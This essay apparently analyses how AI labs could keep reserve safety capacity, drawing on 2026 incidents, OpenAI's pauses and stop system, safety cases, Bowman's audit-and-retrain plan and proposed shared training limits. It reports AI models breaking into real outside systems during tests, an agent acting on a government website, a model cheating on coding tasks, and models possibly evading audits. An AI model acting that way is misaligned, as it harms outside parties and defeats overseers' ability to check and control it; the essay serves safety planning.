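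OpenAI concludes that computing power stays valuable under new controls and that people will find other uses for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that the figures also measure how little a restriction achieves, even inside a company that wanted it to work. Both points are right, but they apply to different aims. It hardly matters that researchers use the machines for something else if the aim is to keep a dangerous model out of insecure environments, but a limit on one model does very little to slow AI research until safety work catches up.

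OpenAI divides the figures by model and not by purpose, so safety teams cannot tell what the 12.8 reassigned processors were used for or whether safety work had first claim on them. The processors could have run safety tests on other models, or training for the next product.

### A faster way to stop

OpenAI has built a central system for stopping models. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system is connected to every research job in which a model produces output, and that it halts the output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. If the system goes down, model output stops too. A breakdown therefore interrupts research, whereas in September a model was left running.

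Control Room should also make stops less disruptive. In July OpenAI shut down a service that many teams needed, but it can now stop a single job. Staff will probably be more willing to use a control that interrupts a single experiment than one that also interrupts their colleagues' work.

Human work still takes up most of the response time. The 35 seconds begin when someone decides to intervene. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI designed its monitoring to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. Even if everything works as planned, a model could run for about an hour before it stops. Staff then have to find the cause, fix it and test the fix, which took up to 11 days in September.

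### How the other companies responded

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. But Anthropic did not follow OpenAI's example of pausing in August. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports Anthropic's argument that its guardrails prevent the kind of behaviour that might require a pause.

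That is hard to reconcile with the incidents, which Anthropic itself judged to involve misaligned behaviour. Perhaps the guardrails work in ordinary use and training but did not fully cover the tests. If so, the tests still needed better controls, but a general pause in training might not have been the best way to get them.

Anthropic had to find people, including interpretability researchers, for its investigations, which may have contributed to the shortfall in its alignment goal. Its delay of at least six weeks to its next model came only in November. On the available evidence, Anthropic first used its existing safety staff for the work and added time to its schedule later, while OpenAI added time at once by stopping research.

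Each approach can delay safety work. OpenAI's security rules kept some safety researchers waiting for new environments. At Anthropic, research could continue during the investigations, but people who would normally work on long-term safety problems had to help with urgent ones. Neither company has published enough about its staff to show which approach delayed safety work more.

Google and Meta had similar incidents. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026) report that both companies confirmed break-ins by their models. It is unclear how many people investigated, where they came from, or whether either company postponed any training or releases, so we can't tell from these cases whether the companies had spare capacity.

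### Was stopping the reserve?

OpenAI may have had no spare capacity that summer and so had to stop its research to create some. The history of its monitoring supports this reading. Before July, OpenAI concentrated on monitoring the jobs it considered riskiest and did not monitor all training and tool use. Later tests led it to believe that the safeguards on its public products, which it had not applied to the research that went wrong, would have prevented the Hugging Face incident. It found the computing power for broader monitoring only after the incident. But the gap in monitoring may have come from misjudging the risk rather than from a shortage of machines.

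There are also signs of a backlog. On 25 September OpenAI was still reviewing several incidents from the summer. TechSpot reports that in September the company told Australian authorities about an agent's behaviour on a government website in June. Fully booked investigators could explain such a long delay, but so could OpenAI discovering the June incident late. In that case, better detection would have helped more than extra investigators.

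The other reading is that OpenAI's ability to stop work was its reserve, and that this reserve worked. Its researchers dropped a lot of work when they had to, and most of Astra's experiments in late July were for the repairs. The company released Astra within about a month of the August finding and resumed its most advanced training 11 days after the September incident. It could evidently withstand a pause of weeks, despite strong competition.

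August is the best case for this view because OpenAI had a written rule and acted on a warning before Astra had caused any known harm. July and September are weaker cases because OpenAI stopped its research only after the agents had reached systems they should not have. Stopping gave staff time to prevent a repeat, but spare capacity to test the controls beforehand might have prevented the incidents themselves.

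OpenAI also had to stop again 23 days after restarting its largest run, even though it had used the earlier pause to better isolate its research from the internet. It may have restarted before that work was thorough enough, or a longer pause may not have revealed the remaining flaw. The first pause probably helped, since OpenAI's detection had improved enough to raise an alert within 15 minutes.

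I think the evidence favours the view that being able to stop other work gives companies a reserve of machines, because staff redirected many machines within days. The evidence leans towards there having been too few people in reserve, but I am inferring this from delays and unfinished work because nobody has published staff numbers.

A record of who worked on each incident would best show whether stopping research freed the people OpenAI needed as well as machines. If the investigators came from product work and capability research, and existing safety projects stayed on schedule, then it did. If most of them came from other safety teams whose projects then ran late, the company had spare machines but no spare specialists.

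The release dates managers were planning for before the incidents would also be informative. If Astra was always due in early September, OpenAI's schedule had about a month of slack. If it was due in early August, OpenAI delayed the release by about a month, creating the time only when it needed it.

It would also help to know how often staff received serious alerts and did not pause. OpenAI announced the wider September pause five days after the incident, and only hours after disclosing other incidents involving government websites. Staff may have needed those days to understand the problem, or public attention may have pushed the company to act. OpenAI could publish how many highest-priority alerts it had, how many staff dismissed within 30 minutes, and how many led to a pause. Cases from the last week before a release would be most useful, because a pause is most disruptive then and outsiders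 don't yet know anything is wrong. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it expects to "hit pause" again, so it should have more cases to report.

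## Ways to build reserve capacity into safety plans

OpenAI freed capacity for its repairs in 2026 by stopping research at short notice. Since it expects to pause again, it could decide now which work would stop and who would be free to help. Companies, researchers and regulators have proposed several ways to arrange a reserve in advance. The proposals differ most in how much they cost and in whether one company can sustain them while its rivals keep no reserve.

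### Five goals and a six-week surprise

A hypothetical company has five safety goals and one team to meet them. Each goal takes the whole team five weeks. Managers want to release a model at the end of week 25, and their argument that it is safe relies on meeting all five goals. At the end of week 7, an incident takes the whole team away from this work for six weeks.

One version of the plan has no buffer. In the other, managers put a shared six-week buffer at the end, promise the release for week 31, and set no public dates for the individual goals.

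| Goal | Due with no buffer | Due with a pooled buffer | Finished after the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Week 5 | – | Week 5 |
| 2 | Week 10 | – | Week 16 |
| 3 | Week 15 | – | Week 21 |
| 4 | Week 20 | – | Week 26 |
| 5 | Week 25 | Week 31 | Week 31 |

The team finishes in week 31 under both plans, because a buffer doesn't make anyone work faster. But if the plan has a buffer, the managers can wait in week 25 and still be on time. Without one, they have to either break their promise to customers or release the model with three of the five goals complete.

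Splitting the six weeks into five buffers of 1.2 weeks would protect the final date equally well if staff started the next goal early whenever they could. But the team would still miss the dates for goals 2, 3 and 4 by up to 3.6 weeks, and each miss would give somebody a reason to trim the work.

How much delay the buffer adds depends on what the company does in years without an incident. Suppose the incident has a 20% chance of happening. If the company always waits until week 31, it delays the release by six weeks every time, so the buffer is worth having only if releasing with two goals unfinished would do more harm than 30 weeks of delay. If it promises week 31 but releases the model as soon as the team finishes, the delay occurs only when the incident happens, so the buffer is worth having if releasing with those goals unfinished would do more harm than six weeks of delay. The second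 rule causes much less delay on average, but it works only if staff don't use up the spare time.

Even if the company adds a six-week buffer before every release, each one comes only six weeks later than it could have, as long as training of the next model continues during the buffer. The delay grows only if the buffer holds up other work. For example, a safety team that sat idle for six weeks after every five goals would meet about a fifth fewer goals a year.

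A six-week pool can't cover a nine-week incident or two six-week incidents. Managers can also use it up before any incident happens, as NASA's managers did, so the company has to decide who may draw on it.

### Margins required by rule

If a regulator makes every company hold a buffer, no company falls behind its competitors by holding one. The European Union has moved towards this. Under its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, companies that sign the safety chapter promise to include a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. The margin must account for tests that miss some of a model's abilities and safeguards that people get around. Signatories also promise to give their evaluators adequate time, staff and computing power.

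The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is binding. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and it set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine them. OpenAI's governance framework of May 2026 is partly a response to the Code.

METR calculated that progress at Anthropic had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just below the threshold of 2. If such estimates had a standard error of 0.2 (an invented figure) and there were no other evidence, the chance that the true factor is above 2 would be about 44%. A company that wanted to limit this chance to 5% would need a margin of 0.33, so it would have to treat the threshold as crossed once it measured 1.67.

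The Code doesn't set a size for the margin, and a word like "adequate" is vague enough that a company in a hurry could apply it to two weeks of testing. Regulators still have good reason to avoid a single number, since hospitals applied the 85% bed figure to wards it didn't suit. They could instead require each company to publish its own margin and report whenever it used any of it. A good first measure would be the number of days between the end of testing and the release. Companies would also have to list any planned tests they dropped, because otherwise they could lengthen that gap by testing less.

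A margin required by law protects a careful company only from rivals subject to the same regulator. Meta declined to sign the Code in 2025 but is still subject to the Act if it offers its models in Europe. A developer that stays out of the European market can ignore both. Any company can adopt a margin without waiting for the law, but it bears the burden alone.

### Training that waits for evidence

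A company can also make the next step depend on evidence instead of a date. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applied to AI the idea from other industries that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, tie such a safety case to "a given context". An argument that a model is safe in a sealed environment gives little assurance once the model reaches the internet.

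OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in training on 28 September 2026, during its second big pause. It called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that an AI safety case can't yet be as rigorous as one for aviation or nuclear power. The process is fairly demanding even so, according to a Chinese news report by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*:

1. Before starting or continuing a frontier run of reinforcement learning, the training team writes a safety case covering alignment, containment and monitoring.
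2. Someone outside the work on the case writes a dissent report that looks for holes in it and gives an independent view of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head of safety, the chief scientist, and a research head or vice-president, and any one of them can veto the run.
4. During the run, training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time.
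5. If staff discover a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, they start a prepared procedure for pausing every affected run.

This gives safety work as much time as it needs, provided the reviewers insist on the evidence. But the company has to plan for the wait. If each of three reviewers independently had a 10% chance of finding a reason to stop a run, a schedule that assumed approval every time would be wrong for 27% of runs. The dissent report also takes a qualified person away from other safety work. 卜 expects the guidelines to lengthen training and raise the cost of compliance.

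The fifth step could be the most disruptive, because one flaw in a shared system can invalidate several safety cases on the same day. A company with no other useful work ready for the affected researchers and machines will be under pressure to decide that the flaw is minor.

The reviewers also have reasons to want the run to go ahead. OpenAI's chief scientist can veto a run but is responsible for the company's goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI tries to offset this incentive by counting safety in performance reviews and making a senior leader directly responsible for each run's safety case. Internal oversight bodies can read the safety cases, and auditors get enough access to check them. These measures are sensible, but nobody outside the company can veto a run.

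OpenAI adopted the guidelines without waiting for its rivals, so the design doesn't require rivals to adopt them too. But the fear of losing ground is more reasonable with this design than with a six-week buffer, because nobody knows in advance how long it will take to gather the evidence. Combining this design with a fixed buffer would help. If safety cases usually take three weeks longer than planned, managers can add those three weeks to the schedule and argue about breaking a promise only in exceptional cases.

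### A reserved share of machines and staff

In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called on companies to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Williams and Freund later made a similar suggestion, a minimum level of staff or investment for Anthropic's safety goals, but gave no number. Either rule would probably increase the amount of safety work, but it would create a reserve only if some of the required staff or money stayed uncommitted or could easily be freed.

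OpenAI's Superalignment pledge shows the risk of vague wording. It set no yearly minimum and gave the team no right to claim machines. Fortune (2024) later questioned whether people should trust OpenAI's other public commitments. A vague reserve can therefore do some harm even when it costs the company nothing, because people will doubt the company's next promise.

The invented company shows how large a useful reserve of staff might be. Suppose its safety team has five people, so the incident takes 30 person-weeks. At the end of week 7, the five goals still need another 90 person-weeks of work. If one extra person can drop a research project and join the team at that point, six people finish the 120 person-weeks in 20 weeks, and the company meets its goals in week 27. With two extra people, the team finishes in about 17 weeks, in week 24, ahead of the original date.

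So a reserve of two people for a team of five can replace the six-week buffer, but doing so interrupts two research projects for 17 weeks. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that everyone can do everyone else's work and that adding people never slows a task down. If the incident needs a biologist and both reserve staff are security engineers, they can help only by taking over other work.

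A company can reserve machines for its safety team without giving up much research computing. Suppose the head of safety may take 5% of the research machines within an hour, without asking an executive, for up to ten days a year. Keeping those machines idle all year would waste 5% of the company's research computing. If they run ordinary experiments until they are needed, research loses them for at most ten days, which is about 0.14% of the year's computing, plus whatever work the interruption destroys. Researchers can keep that loss small by saving their progress often.

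It's hard to argue that a company would fall behind by giving up so little, even if it acted alone. Managers may be more worried that the safety team will call every inconvenience an emergency. A limit of ten days a year addresses most of that worry, since a team that uses them on routine reruns won't have them for an incident. The limit also protects the safety team, because a researcher who loses machines for three days knows that the arrangement is temporary.

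### Plans that expect some parts to fail

The designs so far leave room for unspecified surprises. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, by the researcher Sam Bowman, plans for a specific failure, in which the company tries and fails to align a model, or give it the intended goals and behaviour. Bowman compares the plan to bowling with bumpers along the gutters, so that a badly aimed ball can still reach the pins.

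Staff audit the model several times during training, using many methods in parallel, some to examine its behaviour and others its internal activity. If an audit finds signs of misalignment, staff look for the likely cause, rewind the training as far as necessary, and try again. They repeat this until the audits find nothing, or until their attempts keep failing in the same way and they have to change the plan. They can also return to looking for a cause because of what monitoring finds after release. In a small example Bowman gives from Claude 3.7, an earlier model, audits of partly trained versions found that it cheated on coding tasks, and staff partly fixed this by adjusting the training.

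A schedule has to include time for those repeats. Suppose each round of training and auditing takes three weeks and has a 50% chance of a clean result. The average is two rounds, or six weeks, but a company that wants to be about 94% sure of finishing needs time for four rounds, or 12 weeks. Managers who allow only three weeks are assuming that the first attempt will succeed. Bowman admits that each retry may mean throwing away much of an expensive training run. He also writes that if alignment turns out to be slow, the plan works only if competition and regulation leave developers enough time, so a company that uses bumpers still has to get the slack from somewhere else.

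Repeated retraining also weakens the evidence from audits. Every time staff retrain a model until it passes, they may be selecting for a misaligned model that the audits can't catch. Even without that effect, a long run of failures suggests that training often produces misaligned models, which makes the one that finally passes more likely to be misaligned. Suppose the audits catch nine in ten misaligned models and never reject an aligned one. If half of all training attempts produce a misaligned model, about 9% of the models that pass are misaligned. If nine in ten attempts do, about 47% of the models that pass are misaligned.

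Bowman thinks a company with many different excellent audits might run the loop thousands of times without damaging them much, but a company with two or three methods could fail after a handful of rounds. He wants other researchers to test the audits by building deliberately misaligned models and trying to get them past the audits. This is probably the kind of testing that Anthropic did less of than it intended before it retired its alignment goal. It is also the work I would least like to see postponed, because the loop depends on the quality of the audits.

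He expects the approach to stop working once models reason far better than people, because such models might evade the audits in ways nobody has thought of. He hopes earlier AI systems will be doing much of the safety research by then. That hope depends on those systems being aligned.

Some writers on AI safety would apply the same caution to the whole plan, since a plan that depends on many steps can be likely to fail even if each step is likely to work. They prefer what they call breadth-first plans, which pursue several routes that depend on different conditions. If three independent routes each have a 20% chance of working, there is a 49% chance that at least one works. Google DeepMind's April 2025 safety plan has some of this breadth, because the company tries to train models not to pursue harmful goals and separately tries to limit the damage a model could do if that training fails.

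If the number of staff is fixed, working on three routes slows progress on each. The chance that at least one route succeeds also falls if they share a weakness. If all three rely on noticing when a model is deceiving its testers, for example, one very deceptive model could defeat them all. Several routes provide redundancy, but they provide slack only if staff can move from a route that has failed to one that still needs them. A company could plan for this by deciding in advance what result would make it abandon a route.

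Neither approach needs rivals to join. But Bowman thinks the depth of an investigation should depend partly on the competition, since it makes more sense to look into every ambiguous warning if other developers aren't already taking much greater risks. The reasoning is understandable, but it means the audits would become less thorough during a close race, when mistakes are also more likely.

### Spending a lead over rivals

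A company that is ahead can use its lead as a reserve of time. Anthropic's scaling policy already includes a version of this, because a clear lead is one of the two situations in which the company commits to delaying a highly capable model.

Some AI safety researchers have planned how a responsible company might use a lead of one to twelve months. By default, it would keep developing its models until they could do most safety research themselves. It would then stop making them more capable and spend most of the lead using them, under close control, to work out how to trust them and their successors. It would reserve a little time for the period after that. The researchers vary the plan according to political support, because governments that wanted to slow AI down could provide far more time than one company can. They think the single-company plan could easily end with people losing control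 of AI.

Waiting before spending the lead makes sense if AI speeds up safety research, but the gain depends on how much it also speeds up rivals. Suppose a company is ahead by as much progress as a rival makes in six months at today's speed. If it pauses development now, it gets six months of ordinary safety research before the rival catches up. If it pauses later, when its models have made its research three times as fast, it gets the equivalent of 18 months, as long as the rival still works at the old speed. If the rival's research is also three times as fast, the rival catches up in two months, and the company again gets only six months' worth of safety research. It has also taken the risk of developing more dangerous models before pausing.

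Ordinary delays use up the same lead that a company relies on for the most dangerous stage. A six-week delay takes up nearly a quarter of a six-month lead, so the company needs a second, smaller buffer for everyday problems.

This design doesn't need an agreement with rivals, but it only works for a company that is ahead of them. Two companies that are level have no lead to use, although they are under the most pressure to hurry. A lead is also hard to measure, and the company that would have to slow down judges for itself whether its lead is clear. Managers who have worked for years to get ahead may find reasons to think their lead isn't clear. A measure of progress that worked across companies would make claims about a lead easier to check.

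### Limits that rivals share

OpenAI has proposed a measure like this as part of an agreement between companies. Comparing an agreement with the alternatives makes its appeal clearer.

| Design | Do rivals have to join? | What a company risks by acting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled buffer before a release | No | A lag about as long as the buffer |
| Legal safety margin | Yes, if they answer to the same regulator | Losing customers to companies the law doesn't reach |
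| Evidence before training continues | No | A wait of unknown length |
| Machines and staff on work they can drop | No | Very little until an emergency |
| Bumpers and several routes | No | Time for retraining, and slower work on each route |
| Spending a lead | No, but they have to be behind | The lead |
| Shared limit | Yes, all the leading ones | Whatever its rivals gain while it waits |

*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on an essay that Jakub Pachocki published on 22 November. Pachocki wants leading developers to promise not to cross common limits until they understand their models better and have better tools for monitoring them. He suggests basing the limits on several measurements, including perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). He doesn't say where the first limit should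 be.

OpenAI gives its scores as logarithms. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts them at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.76 when models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" between about 0.68 and 0.70, in a passage quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026). He doesn't know what they will be, and thinks today's tests may not be designed to detect them.

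These numbers give a rough estimate of the threshold buffer. The score fell by 0.23 in about four years. At that average pace, it would take about a year to fall from 0.76 to 0.70. It could take much less if progress has sped up, and OpenAI's unreleased models may already be below 0.76. A limit at 0.70 would leave no buffer if the new abilities appeared at that score.

Comparing companies by this score is difficult because their models divide text into pieces of different sizes. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more pieces per word, which lowers their score for each piece. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 100 pieces and the other into 130. If the first scores 0.76, the second scores 0.58 and appears to be far past the limit. Measuring the score per character would fix this, but the companies also test their models on different text.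 OpenAI uses internal code that it keeps out of training, and Anthropic uses its own code, according to The Rupture Brief. A neutral evaluator could hold a common set of texts, as long as none of it leaked into anyone's training data.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan raised a more serious problem in his reply of 4 December. Perplexity measures a model straight after pre-training, but companies can improve it a great deal later. The Rupture Brief reports his example that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both score near 0.904, while Anthropic's internal index of capabilities gives them 127 and 142.5. Kaplan argues that if companies capped only pre-training, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Pachocki's "other measurements" could cover that stage too, but somebody would have to choose them. Kaplan also wants evaluators embedded in the companies, whereas Pachocki's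 essay has no outside verifier.

A shared limit could also give less time than it seems to. Companies waiting at the limit would keep buying machines and improving their algorithms. If effective compute kept growing ninefold a year, they would have three times as much after six months and could use it all as soon as the limit lifted. Every company would also want its new model tested at the same time, and outside evaluators are already short of staff. The agreement would have to limit the size of each company's next step, as well as when it could start.

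OpenAI has begun to address some of this. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman later proposed a series of thresholds at which developers would show that their safeguards are adequate. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* explains that the first check would cover how well people can monitor a model, but that the company did not say what would count as passing. Until someone defines that, a company's managers can't estimate how long they would have to wait or know what they would be agreeing to.

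Getting every leading developer to agree to a limit may be the hardest part. In October, Altman took OpenAI's staff through three proposals the industry had discussed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicted that the company would discover how hard it is to pace AI at all, let alone with every leading developer. If one important rival refuses, the others must choose between dropping the limit and letting that rival move ahead. Stanciuc notes that Altman and Pachocki have both said no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do. OpenAI can hold that position and still want an agreement, but the position commits it to keeping some reserve capacity even without one.

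Governments could make a limit binding on companies that would never adopt one voluntarily. Anthropic's current policy proposals focus on stopping the deployment of dangerous systems. Anthropic could extend them to the speed of development through its roadmap goal on the pace of AI development, which is due on 15 January 2027.

Companies could agree on a simpler rule in the meantime, such as waiting at least four weeks between the end of testing and the release of any model that passes a capability threshold. They wouldn't have to compare perplexity scores or capability indexes, because four weeks is the same length at every company. Outsiders could check the gap if each company published both dates and the tests it had planned. The rule wouldn't cover models that companies use only internally, and a company could still rush its tests to start the four weeks sooner. But a rival that followed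 the rule would face the same delay, and a company that found a serious problem in the third week would have time to fix it.
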